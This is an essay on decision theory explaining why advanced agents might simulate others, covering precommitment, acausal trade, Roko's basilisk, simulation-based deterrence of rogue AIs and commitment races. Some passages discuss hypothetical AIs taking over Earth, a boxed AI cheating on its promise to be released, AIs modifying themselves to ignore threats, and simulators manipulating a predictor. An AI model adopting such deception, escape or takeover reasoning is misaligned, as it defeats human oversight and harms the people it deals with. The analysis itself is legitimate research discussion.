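# Precommitment and terminal goals as explanations of why advanced agents would simulate others

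## What the two explanations say

A simulation of a mind reproduces how that mind thinks and chooses. People run crude simulations every day. Someone with bad news for a sister, for example, imagines beforehand how she will reply. An agent with vastly more computing power might do this in such detail that the imagined person has experiences of her own and takes her surroundings for the ordinary world. Decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, includes a family of thought experiments about this possibility. In these, an agent called the simulator runs a simulation of a mind, called the simulated observer, which cannot tell from its experience that it is simulated. The simulator rewards or punishes the observer according to the observer's choices, hoping to influence the target, a separate, unsimulated agent that might act differently if it expected such treatment.

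The best-known relative of these thought experiments is Roko's basilisk, which a user called Roko proposed in 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog that often discusses decision theory and artificial intelligence. According to LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, Roko argued that a sufficiently powerful AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but failed to help bring it into existence. Commenters objected that the AI, once it existed, would by default regard the torture as a waste of resources, because the decisions it wanted to influence would already have been made.

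If a simulator's target lived long before it, or lives too far away for any signal to pass between them, rewarding or punishing the people in a simulation does nothing to the target. Running a detailed simulation also takes energy and computing power that the simulator could use for something else. There are two main explanations of why a capable agent would run one anyway. It may have committed itself earlier to a policy of running such simulations, when the commitment looked useful, or it may want the simulation for its own sake.

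### The basic concepts

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this a "final goal" and contrasts it with an instrumental reason, which is a reason to do something because it helps bring about something else. One of Bostrom's examples is filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but most people do it because not doing it would cause trouble that gets in the way of nearly everything else they want, and they would stop if that trouble went away.

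Precommitment means binding oneself now to a later act that one may then have no other reason to perform. Suppose a parent who is enjoying an afternoon at the beach tells a child that the whole family will go home if the child throws sand again. If the child does, the parent has to decide whether to pack up. Carrying out the committed act when the time comes is called follow-through. Promises have the same structure as threats. According to LessWrong's account of the basilisk, an agent that can bind itself to a promise that no longer benefits it can also bind itself to a threat that would harm its own interests to carry out.

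The parent, though, has a fairly ordinary reason to leave, because the child will then believe the next warning. A simulator dealing with an unreachable target has no later encounter in which following through would help. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade*, an article on cooperation between agents who cannot interact, rules out any reliance on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Follow-through is therefore much harder to explain for the simulator than for the parent.

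Acausal influence is the proposed way for a threat or promise to matter to someone who never receives it. It is a link between two agents' choices that comes from reasoning about each other, without any signal between them. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station, with no phones, may both walk to the big clock because each expects the other to think of it. Tim Chan's *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025) describes acausal interactions as cases where agents influence one another without communication or any other causal action.

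The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. In LessWrong's version, both players get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. If each player faces an exact copy of itself, causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, still recommends defecting, because a player gets $15 rather than $10 if the copy cooperates and $1 rather than nothing if it defects. But the copies will make the same move, so they get $1 each if they follow this recommendation and can get $10 each if they take their similarity into account, even though neither influences the other's choice.

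The last concept is self-locating credence, which is how confident someone is about which of several indistinguishable observers they are. If ten patients wake in identical windowless rooms, nine on the ground floor and one upstairs, a patient who knows only this may well be 90 per cent confident of being on the ground floor. Similarly, if a simulator runs *N* copies of a target's situation and everyone in that situation divides their confidence evenly, each will have a credence of *N*/(*N* + 1) in being simulated. That is 90 per cent for nine copies and 99.9 per cent for 999. Small flaws in the copies need not help an observer tell which they are in. Someone who knows that the simulated rooms have slightly bluer walls can't use that fact without knowing how blue the real room's walls are. Philosophers disagree about whether confidence ought to divide evenly.

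### The argument for the two-way division

With these terms in hand the argument is short. The simulator cannot communicate with the target, so nothing that happens in the simulation can change what the target does. An act that cannot change an outcome is not a means to it. The simulator therefore has no instrumental reason to reward or punish anyone in the simulation, and an agent clever enough to build the thing is unlikely to have overlooked this. If it goes ahead anyway, then either the simulation is something it wants terminally or it precommitted. (The two can lie very close together, since one way to bind oneself is to acquire a new goal.)

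The conclusion depends on at least four premises, and each of them is open to question.

One assumption is that nobody whose behaviour matters to the simulator can see what it does. The simulator may be unable to influence its original target but still able to influence other agents. If it expects to bargain with neighbours later, it might punish simulated people now to show those neighbours that it keeps its word, which is the same reason the parent on the beach has. The argument therefore requires the simulator to be permanently isolated from every possible audience. Some of the thought experiments stipulate this, but it is a strong assumption to make about a real agent in a populated universe.

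The premise that an act can be a means only to what it causes is more contested. In a 2014 comment quoted in LessWrong's account of the basilisk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blog's founder, concedes that under causal decision theory, carrying out a threat afterwards cannot improve the past. He adds that this is not the only decision theory, and that most challenges to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma are also implicit challenges to this objection. A simulator that reasons like the cooperating copies may hold that its decision to punish is linked to the target's expectation of punishment, because the target formed that expectation by working out how the simulator decides. On that view, the simulator has something like an instrumental reason to punish when it decides, even if it never precommitted.

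This case is closest to what decision theorists call updateless choice, which means acting on the policy that looked best before one learned one's situation. An updateless agent behaves as if it had precommitted, although it never did. LessWrong's article on acausal trade treats the two descriptions as interchangeable, saying that such trade can also be described as both sides committing to cooperate. It therefore seems reasonable to read "precommitment" broadly enough to include agents that stick to a policy because of how it looked from an earlier standpoint, rather than add a third explanation. The word then no longer implies a past event. An updateless simulator also needs a target that can predict it and responds to the prediction. LessWrong states explicitly that decision theories able to follow through on acausal threats and promises are not thereby open to blackmail, so updateless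 reasoning does not necessarily make an agent vulnerable to threats.

The two-way division also assumes that the simulation has no other use. In the dialogue *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a sceptic suggests that someone might simulate the earth for entertainment, or as social science, to explore alternative histories. A simulator might also want information about how certain agents behave. These are ordinary instrumental reasons, and they require no contact with the people simulated. They limit the argument without refuting it, because a historian who wants to know how a war might have gone has a reason to simulate it, but no obvious reason to reward the participants afterwards according to how they chose. The division is most plausible as a claim about why a simulator would treat simulated people according to their choices in order to influence someone it cannot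 reach. It is much less plausible as a claim about why anyone would simulate anything.

Finally, the argument rests on the assumption that the simulator acts for its own reasons. It might instead be mistaken about whether its target can be reached, or it might be running a policy that its designers installed for purposes it does not share, in which case the commitment was theirs. Superintelligence makes the mistake less likely but does little to rule out an installed policy, and a full list of explanations would need to distinguish the simulator's commitments from its designers'.

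### The no-audience test

Both kinds of simulator may act in exactly the same way, so observing their behavior may not distinguish them. They differ in what they would do if no target could ever respond to the prospect of a simulation. A simulator with a sufficiently strong terminal goal would still run the simulation, but one that precommitted would not, because it made the commitment only to elicit that response.

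A test that distinguishes the two explanations has to assume that no response was possible at any point in the simulator's history, including when it settled on its policy. A committed simulator may carry on even after it discovers that its target never existed, if its commitment made no exception for that case. It is like a pianist who has signed a contract for a concert, compared with one who plays because she loves playing. If nobody comes on the night, both may still play, the first because her contract obliges her to, so you can't tell their motives from whether they play. If there had never been any prospect of an audience, only the pianist who loves playing would play, because nobody would have offered the other a contract.

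A simulator might have a terminal wish to see copies of certain people suffer for what those people did. This wish depends on the people having existed and acted, but not on their having foreseen the simulation or responded to the prospect of it. The simulator would go ahead even if they could not have foreseen it, so its motive is terminal, even if it acts much like an agent carrying out a threat.

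Mixed motives complicate the result. Suppose that running a simulation uses up 10 units of whatever the simulator values. The simulator values having the simulation for its own sake at 4 units, and it expects the prospect of the simulation to change the targets' behaviour in ways worth another 8. It will commit, because 12 is more than 10. Without the targets' response, only the 4 units remain, and it will not run the simulation. The answer to the test is then "no", although a terminal goal contributed a third of the expected value. The test detects only whether that goal would have been enough on its own.

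The test also gives a misleading "yes" for simulators like the historian, who need no response from any target but want the simulation only as a means. It separates terminal goals from precommitments only once those other uses have been ruled out.

### Why the motive matters to an observer

An observer who may be in a simulation cannot apply the test to the simulator, but it can consider what each answer would imply about its own position, and these implications differ considerably.

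If the simulator precommitted, it was trying to get something from a target, so its treatment of the target makes sense only if it depends on a choice that the target could have made and the simulator cared about. The target must also have been able to foresee the treatment, which is why Roko expected the AI to single out people who had already thought about the argument. An observer who has some idea of what simulators tend to want could therefore guess what they reward. The observer's general disposition also matters. LessWrong's discussion of blackmail suggests that the best general policy is to commit credibly to never giving in, since threatening someone known never to give in gains the threatener nothing. If targets predictably follow this policy, a simulator that cares only about their response has no reason to precommit.

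None of this applies to a simulator with a terminal goal. Stubbornness does not deter it, because it was not relying on anyone's compliance. Its goal may be nearly anything. Bostrom argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, and gives the example of an artificial agent that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. A simulator might reward generosity for its own sake, punish it, or treat everyone alike regardless of what they do. Unless some of these goals are more common among simulators than their opposites, an observer who became certain of living in such a simulation would still not know which choices to change.

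## How a commitment to simulate is supposed to change behaviour

A simulator that precommits expects its commitment to work in five steps. It adopts a policy of reproducing its target's situation and rewarding or punishing whoever is in the simulation for what they choose. The target works out that the simulator has this policy. It realises that a simulated observer would see exactly what it sees, so it can't be sure whether it is the simulated one. Since it may be the one awaiting the reward or punishment, it changes its choice. The simulator then spends the resources needed to run the simulation.

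Restaurant chains do something similar when they send inspectors who pose as ordinary diners. The chain gains nothing from serving an inspector a good dinner, but it pays for the visits because a waiter who can't tell inspectors from customers will be polite to both. If the chain stopped sending inspectors, the waiters would find out and become ruder. A simulator's target, however, never finds out whether the simulation took place, so it can rely only on its prediction.

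The third step, the target's uncertainty about where it is, matters because it changes the target's incentives. A target that ranks acts by what they cause has no reason to give anything up for a distant copy unless it cares about the copy. But if the target may itself be the copy, its choice may cause its own reward or punishment, so it has to take that possibility into account. How much weight the possibility deserves is a separate dispute.

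### When the policy is worth adopting

Let Δ*p* be the rise in the probability that the target complies, *V* the value of compliance to the simulator, *q* the probability that the simulator will have to run the simulation, and *C* the cost of running it. The policy is worth adopting if

Δ*p* × *V* > *q* × *C*.

Suppose the policy raises the probability of compliance from 0.2 to 0.5, compliance is worth 100 to the simulator, and the simulator is certain to have to run the simulation, which uses resources worth 10. The expected gain from compliance is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so before the target chooses, adopting the policy is worth 30 − 10 = 20. After the target has chosen, running the simulation can't change whether the simulator gets the 100, and it still uses up the 10. The problem of follow-through is whether the simulator would run it anyway.

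If an ordinary threat works, the person who made it doesn't have to carry it out. The parent on the beach, for example, doesn't have to pack up if the child behaves. A simulator can't count on avoiding the simulation in this way, because it may never learn what the target did, and because the target has no reason to think it might be in a simulation unless the simulator would actually run one. So *q* may stay high however well the policy works. Offering rewards takes further resources, since the simulator has to provide more of them when more of the simulated observers comply.

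### Nelson's promise to a hostile AI

Rolf Nelson proposed using this mechanism in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced artificial intelligence. In his example, either a friendly AI or a rogue one arrives in 2040. The rogue AI's only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it will turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do it, killing everyone. Somebody in 2007 who can't affect which AI arrives can still make a public promise. If the friendly AI arrives, they will ask it in about 2050 to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and they will run the copy until it believes it is about to destroy mankind. If the copy goes ahead, they will shut it down before it finishes its calculation. If it makes itself friendly instead, they will let it finish. A rogue AI that has read the internet knows about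 the promise, and can't tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050.

In Nelson's example, the simulator can act only if the friendly AI arrived, and the target exists only if it didn't, so they share no history and no signal could pass between them. The example also depends on what the rogue AI wants. An AI that wants to complete a calculation can do so inside a simulation, but one that wants paperclips may not count simulated ones. In that case, nothing it does inside a simulation matters to it, and it will act as though it were outside.

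In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on his blog, Nelson notes that the philosopher Adam Elga had made a similar argument three years earlier about a human villain. An earlier post on the blog models the target's decision with a coin toss between Alice and Bob, who both offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, while Bob would build a hostile one by mistake, and nobody can tell in advance which of them is competent. Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will build a copy of the one Bob would have built, show it the same observations, and switch it off unless it leaves people reasonable autonomy. Nelson sets the hostile AI's payoff at 1 for a ruthless takeover and 0.999 for a considerate one. If its credence in being Alice's copy is *c*, ruthlessness is worth 1 − *c* on average, so it does better by being considerate whenever *c* is above 0.001. The threshold is this low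 because being considerate reduces its payoff so little.

Nelson also tried to limit how much the simulator would give up. In what he called the Open Promise, people would commit themselves before knowing exactly what they were promising, and a later AI would choose the most effective promise for them to keep. It could choose only among promises that would use no more than about 0.00001 of humanity's future resources and improve humanity's prospects by a factor of at least 0.00001, for example by lowering the risk of destruction from 50 per cent to below 49.9995 per cent. If value is proportional to resources, these limits fit the adoption condition, because even the worst permitted promise breaks even. In this example, that promise gains 0.000005 of a full future by making survival more likely. It uses 0.00001 of that future in the half of cases where humanity survives, so the expected loss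 is also 0.000005.

Nelson admitted that neither he nor his readers would accept such an argument if someone tried it on them. He thought an AI might accept it, and that even a small chance of success was worth pursuing given the stakes.

Other members of the mailing list soon reworked the idea as mutual cooperation. In their version, friendly and rogue AIs all simulate one another, and none has the advantage of moving first. A friendly AI that wins uses a small part of its resources for what the rogue AI would have wanted, and a rogue AI that wins spares the people. Each does its part because it expects the other to do the same.

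*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi 2024) describes a detailed version of this trade. A civilisation that succeeds in building a friendly AI would simulate many societies on the verge of building their own. If a hostile AI took over one of these simulations but left the humans alone on their planet, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe. If it didn't leave them alone, the simulators would stop it, though they might still let it run on a server. By complying, an AI that wants as much matter as possible loses one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in a simulation, so it expects to gain more than it loses if its credence in being simulated is above one in eleven.

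The source of the reward matters. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered a plan in which humans ask a hostile AI for half the universe and use some of it to reward simulated copies. The AI scores 1 if it keeps everything, but only 0.51 if it hands over half and receives 1 per cent back, so it refuses. Matolcsi agrees that this plan fails, and instead proposes that the reward come from worlds where humans won outright.

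Sparing the Earth might also delay the AI's expansion into space, so the AI could lose more than one planet. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay could lose it up to a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach, but thinks enough people would be willing to give up more than that. Soares doubts it, because each surviving civilisation would have to give up resources on behalf of a great many failed ones.

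Soares also argued that the simulations are unnecessary, since an AI that accepts acausal trade only needs to predict that the humans would keep their side of the deal. Matolcsi conceded this for such an AI, but still wanted to run the simulations in case the first AI to take over uses causal reasoning, as many people do.

### The commitment has to make a difference

In the worked example, a committed simulator expected to gain 20. An equally convincing bluffer would gain 30, because it would get the same compliance without running the simulation. The policy therefore makes sense only if bluffing works less well. Suppose the target believes a genuine commitment with probability *g* and a bluff with probability *b*, and complies only if it believes. Keeping the commitment is then worth 30*g* − 10 and bluffing is worth 30*b*, so *g* has to exceed *b* by more than 1/3. This visibility condition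 requires the target's choice to depend on whether the simulator would really keep the commitment. If the target would think the commitment was probably genuine either way, the simulator has no reason to keep it.

Soares illustrates the requirement with an AI in a locked box that wants only paperclips and offers its keeper half the universe in return for its release. The keeper looks over its code without fully understanding it and guesses there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI will keep its promise. The keeper therefore expects a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than whatever the next AI will offer, and opens the box. But this keeper can't tell AIs that intend to cheat from those that don't, so both get out equally often. Cheating doesn't reduce the AI's chance of release, and it doubles the number of paperclips, so the AI cheats.

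The more the keeper asks for, the better the keeper must be at telling honest AIs from cheats. If the keeper asks for half the universe, an honest AI does better than a cheat, which keeps all of it, only if the keeper is more than twice as likely to release the honest one. If the keeper asked for a single star system, which Soares puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, almost any ability to tell them apart would seem to be enough. Soares replies that a superintelligence could examine how the keeper made the decision, see that the keeper was looking in the wrong place, and become confident enough to refuse even that, which would take evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses.

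The logic of the requirement is sound, but how damaging it is depends on who has to understand whom. In Soares's example, a weak mind has to understand a much stronger one. In Nelson's proposal, the stronger mind is the target, and it may be very good at predicting what people would do with a friendly AI, even though it has never met that AI. Nelson still required Alice's AI to be transparent to the one it was meant to deter. The hostile AI in his model assigns zero value to any future it can't compute, so it would disregard an opaque simulator, which therefore couldn't count on deterring it. Nelson adds that if the hostile AI's rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, it would seek out futures it couldn't compute.

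Humans who worry about a future superintelligence are in the worst position to meet the condition because they can't inspect its reasoning. They would fear it about as much whether or not it would carry out its threat, so the superintelligence gains nothing by being the kind of agent that follows through.

The same problem arises in the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal. Wei Dai, who devised an early version of updateless decision theory, doubted that anything people do today could bind their descendants to pay. Another commenter answered that a young AI wouldn't know either, would put the chance of payment at 50 per cent, and would still find the deal worthwhile. That may be true, but if the AI's estimate stays at 50 per cent whatever the descendants do, they can keep their planets and lose nothing. Matolcsi's better answer is that a decision to pay is evidence that similar civilisations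 also pay. An AI that understands such civilisations well would then expect payment only if they generally do pay. Its expectation would therefore depend on what these civilisations do as a group, and on any one civilisation's decision only as far as that decision is linked to the others'.

### How a target can resist

A target that would be better off without the threat can try not to find out about it. In a LessWrong discussion of a boxed AI that threatens to torture copies of its keeper, Dai asked why a human or an AI would bother to verify an opponent's commitment when it would prefer the opponent to be unable to commit. One reply was that the opponent may already have committed to punish anyone who refuses to look. Dai agreed that someone who believed this would look, but asked how they would have come to believe it. The target has no wish to verify the commitment to punish refusal either,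 so Dai's original question applies to that commitment too.

Dai's question is a serious problem for threats against a target that can choose what to investigate. It matters less if the target learns about the policy by accident, as Nelson's AI does when it reads the internet. It hardly affects offers, because someone who stands to gain from a promise has good reason to check that it is real.

A target could also modify itself so that it can't understand threats. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that Nelson's rogue AI could do this before it first observed the outside world. Any faithful copy would have made the same modification, so the simulators would be threatening a mind that couldn't understand them. Another commenter worked out when this would be worthwhile if the simulators went ahead with the simulation anyway. Let *P*b be the AI's chance of completing its calculation if it converts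 the Earth, *P*g its chance if it doesn't, and *P*n its credence that it is not in a simulation. A modified AI succeeds only outside the simulation, with probability *P*b × *P*n, while an unmodified one cooperates and succeeds with probability *P*g. The AI should therefore modify itself only if *P*b × *P*n > *P*g. If *P*b is 0.99 and *P*g is 0.90, for example, it would have to be more than about 91 per cent confident that it wasn't in a simulation.

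This calculation treats the simulators' policy as fixed, in which case the AI gains nothing by blinding itself that it couldn't get by ignoring the threat. The modification is attractive mainly because simulators who foresee it may not make the threat. Each side's best move therefore depends on which of them adjusts to the other.

Lucius Bushnaq suggested a different countermeasure in the comments on Matolcsi's essay. A hostile AI that wins could run its own simulations, in which young AIs lose nothing by ignoring humans. Suppose humans had one chance in a thousand of winning and would then run a million simulations. Because the AI nearly always wins, it would need to run only about 100,000 to keep its younger self 99 per cent confident that no human was testing it. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to rewarding the AIs that cooperate, and that humans who care about saving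 the Earth could offer them more than a hostile AI would.

The simplest defence is never to give in to threats, which leaves a simulator nothing to gain by making them. Nelson (2012), in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, accepts that a policy of ignoring coercion, or retaliating against it, could defeat his proposal. Soares goes further and argues that a simulator who justifies a threat by saying it might work has already lost. To influence a target that never gives in, the simulator would have to be willing to carry out the threat even when certain that doing so achieves nothing.

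How the target should respond then depends partly on what counts as a threat. One participant in the discussion of the boxed AI imagined an AI that is already torturing people and offers to stop in exchange for a concession. If it began torturing them to extract the concession, the target should refuse, but if it began because it enjoys torture, the offer leaves both sides better off and the target should accept. The simulator's motive thus affects how the target ought to respond, even when the simulator's behaviour is the same. Matolcsi tries to avoid making a threat by ensuring that even an uncooperative AI ends up glad to have existed.

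### Commitment races

A threatener can respond to a policy of refusal by committing to blackmail people whether or not they would give in. Someone proposed this in the same LessWrong discussion, and others objected that threatening people who never yield only wastes resources. With the earlier figures, if the simulator loses the 10 every time and gains 100 when a threat succeeds, indiscriminate threats are worthwhile as long as they change the choices of more than one target in ten. A single target can't make refusal common enough to prevent that.

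*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both sides reason this way. It considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Such agents do best by committing before the others do. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other must swerve or crash.

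According to Kokotajlo, which agent is "first" depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it decides, not on the date. A simulator in 2050 can therefore be ahead of a target in 2040 if the target works out the simulator's policy before settling its own. The target gets ahead if it has already settled on refusal when it starts thinking about simulators, and the simulator takes this into account. Becoming updateless is also a move in the race, since it amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

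If both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing ten units of land and the first AI can use at most five. The Nash solution gives each of them five, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI three and a third and the second six and two thirds. Each AI regards its own demand as fair and the other's as bullying, so their commitments require them to fight.

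Kokotajlo argues that agents may make commitments before they are clever enough to foresee this problem and choose better ones, because the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit before thinking things through. The rarity of damaging threats among humans is weak evidence that AIs would avoid them. An AI may be able to bind itself permanently by editing its code, which people can't do, and it may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation.

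Kokotajlo presented these claims as tentative, and has since become fairly optimistic that advanced agents will handle the problem better than people do. Real agents usually acquire some resistance to exploitation before they learn any game theory, and a bully gains less as more of them resist. A sceptic replied that would-be exploiters may commit themselves just as stubbornly because they fear losing bargaining power.

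One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, during which each party can see what the others have chosen and withdraw. A simulator and a target with no contact can't arrange this. At most, each could put off thinking about the other's likely commitments until it has worked out how it wants to bargain.

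## Why a simulator would keep its commitment

Once a target has made its choice, a simulator that keeps its commitment uses resources and gains nothing. Economists and philosophers studied this problem long before anyone connected it to simulations, partly because nuclear deterrence depends on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

### The problem of follow-through

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a threat as a person's declaration that they will do something they would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. Promises raise the same difficulty. In one of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim willingly promises silence, but will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess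 to something he wouldn't want known, or do such a thing in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked.

Reinhard Selten, another economist, turned the difficulty into a formal test, subgame perfection, in papers of 1965 and 1975. It requires each player's strategy to remain its best reply from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Economists usually apply the test by working backwards from the last move. In the earlier worked example, compliance was worth 100 to the simulator and running the simulation used up 10. When the simulator's turn comes, running the simulation would lose it 10 and gain it nothing, so it doesn't run it. A target that foresees this has no reason to change its behaviour, and complies with the original probability of 0.2. The simulator therefore expects 0.2 × 100 = 20, while one that could bind itself would expect 0.5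 × 100 − 10 = 40.

Ordinary threats can pass a weaker test, Nash equilibrium, which requires only that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the child on the beach behaves, the parent never has to pack up, and so gains nothing by dropping the threat. A simulator that has to run the simulation whether or not the target complies fails even this test, because if the target's behaviour stays the same, the simulator always saves 10 by not running it.

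The philosopher Gregory Kavka asked whether a rational agent could form the necessary intention. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) considers someone who can probably prevent a terrible attack, but only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people if it happens. Forming this intention seems right, even though the retaliation would be wrong and do no good. But a rational and morally good agent can't form it, because she knows she would have no reason to act on it. Kavka concludes that such an agent might be right to corrupt herself deliberately.

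Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) removes the moral element. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and winners get the money in the morning, hours before they would drink. They keep it whether or not they drink. The rules exclude hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring someone to punish them for not drinking. Kavka thought a rational person would find the money very hard to win, because people can't intend to do something they know they will have no reason to do.

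The simulator is in much the same position, because the target responds to what it thinks the simulator will do, just as the billionaire pays for the intention to drink, not the drinking. But the billionaire has a scanner that reliably detects intentions, and most targets have nothing like it.

### Roko's basilisk

According to LessWrong, Roko's July 2010 argument was about an AI that was meant to be benevolent and would act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, so Roko suggested that it might have precommitted to punishing people who knew about threats to human survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. Roko presented this as a reason not to build one.

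LessWrong explains the supposed mechanism with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob is an AI that will exist only after Alice has acted, but Alice knows his source code exactly. If Bob reasons causally, he will regard her choice as settled and won't waste resources on punishing it. Alice can see this in the code, so she ignores him. But Bob might use Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a computation that other agents may also be running. He can then reason that Alice has in effect been running his decision procedure in her head by modelling him accurately. The standard objection that the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone is therefore right if Bob reasons causally, but it leaves open what he would do if he used timeless decision theory.

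Yudkowsky's further objection applies to both. Bob would most like Alice to believe in the punishment without his having to carry it out. To know that he isn't bluffing, she needs very detailed knowledge of how he makes decisions. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth had enough of this knowledge, even someone deliberately trying to become vulnerable to blackmail. People who merely imagine a vengeful AI therefore don't meet the visibility condition.

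A benevolent AI would also have to count the victims' suffering as a reason against torturing them. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that no AI acting on humanity's considered wishes would torture people for having heard of an argument. He nevertheless deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, as part of a policy against spreading potentially harmful information. Outsiders took this as a sign that LessWrong's users believed the argument, but *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that they generally didn't.

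### Ways of securing follow-through

The most familiar solution is an external arrangement that stops the simulator from backing out later. The simulator could build a machine that runs the simulation on a set date and ignores any later instructions, or it could hand the necessary resources to a trustee. This is harder for a superintelligence than for most agents, because it may be able to dismantle anything it builds, and nobody may be powerful enough to hold it to a contract.

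A more basic difficulty is that the simulator needs a reason to build the device. If it reasons causally and comes into existence after its target has acted, building the machine will seem just as wasteful as running the simulation. Roko's AI is in this position. Only someone who was around earlier, such as its designers, could have had a causal reason to bind it. Nelson's promise avoids the problem because people make it publicly before the rogue AI exists, so the AI can read about it. (An agent might also change its own goals so that it comes to want the simulation, although this blurs the line between the two explanations.)

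Updateless choice needs no device. An updateless agent's policy specifies an act for every situation it might face, and the agent evaluates it with the probabilities it had at the outset. It chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, π),

where *P*(*w*) is the initial probability of a possible world *w*, and *U*(*w*, π) is how good things would be in that world if the agent had that policy, including any effects of other agents' predictions. In the worked example, a policy of running the simulation is worth 40 and a policy of not running it is worth 20. An updateless simulator runs it even after learning what the target did, because this information doesn't enter the calculation.

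People disagree about whether keeping such a commitment is rational. The usual test case is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will give them a lift only if he predicts that they will pay him when they reach a cash machine in town. Once in town, the passenger would be better off not paying. Anthony DiGiovanni and Wei Dai discussed this case in the comments on Matolcsi's essay. DiGiovanni cares only about the real world, and sees no independent reason to let an earlier standpoint overrule a later one. Dai asked why, if only the real world matters, the earlier self would want to bind the later one, who knows more about which world is real. DiGiovanni answered that the two selves have different incentives, because only the earlier one can still gain from the driver's prediction.

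Some simulators have even less reason to keep their commitment than the hitchhiker, who did get the lift. In Nelson's and Matolcsi's proposals, the humans who run the simulations are those who built a friendly AI, and any benefit goes to humans who failed to. The successful humans never needed the commitment, so an updateless argument for keeping it requires them to give weight to a world they know isn't theirs.

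The remaining approach is evidential, in which an agent judges an act by what it would expect to be true if it performed that act. If the simulator doesn't know what its target did, and believes that the target predicted it well, it can treat its own decision to run the simulation as evidence that the target complied. Running it is then worth 40 and not running it is worth 20, as in the updateless calculation. If the simulator already knows what the target did, its decision gives it no further evidence, and running the simulation only loses it 10. Roko's AI would presumably have records of who had donated, so evidential reasoning would give it little reason to punish anyone.

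The table shows what each kind of simulator would do in the worked example, if the target's prediction is linked to the simulator's decision.

| How the simulator decides | Before it learns what the target did | After it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Causally, without a device | Doesn't run the simulation | Doesn't run it |
| Causally, with a device already in place | Runs it | Runs it |
| Evidentially | Runs it | Doesn't run it |
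| Updatelessly | Runs it | Runs it |

"Precommitment" describes the device well, but it fits the updateless and evidential simulators only in the broad sense adopted earlier, since nothing binds them and they do what they think is rational at the time. This affects how long a commitment is likely to last, because an updateless policy lasts only as long as the agent accepts updateless reasoning, whereas a device keeps working even after its owner regrets building it.

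Dai is an example of how that might change. He no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, although he still prefers it to any other specific theory. He wrote that if his future self follows something like it, it will be because his future self thinks it is right, not because of any commitment he makes now. People could build the theory into an AI that would never find a reason to abandon it, but Dai opposed that even more strongly.

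### The malign prior argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described simulators who try to influence a distant agent's beliefs and seem to need no commitment. His argument concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, an idealised method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data observed so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The forecast is a weighted average of what the programs produce next. Running time doesn't count against a program, so a short one can simulate an entire universe for billions of years.

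Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how this might allow outsiders to interfere. Some short programs describe simple universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might discover that their universe is simple, and realise that events in certain parts of it contribute to the forecasts of anyone using the universal prior. They could then simulate the world of someone using the prior and reproduce that person's observations correctly, so that their program continues to influence the forecasts. When an important decision depended on a forecast, they would change the output to suit themselves.

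Xu estimates that specifying a universe with such inhabitants takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes. Someone making an important decision would have at least a million bytes of data, so a program long enough to fit that data would have plenty of room to specify such a universe. The simulators could also concentrate on the few cases that matter to them. If only one universe in a million uses a version of the prior that favours them, they could ignore the rest and put a million times as much effort into predicting that one.

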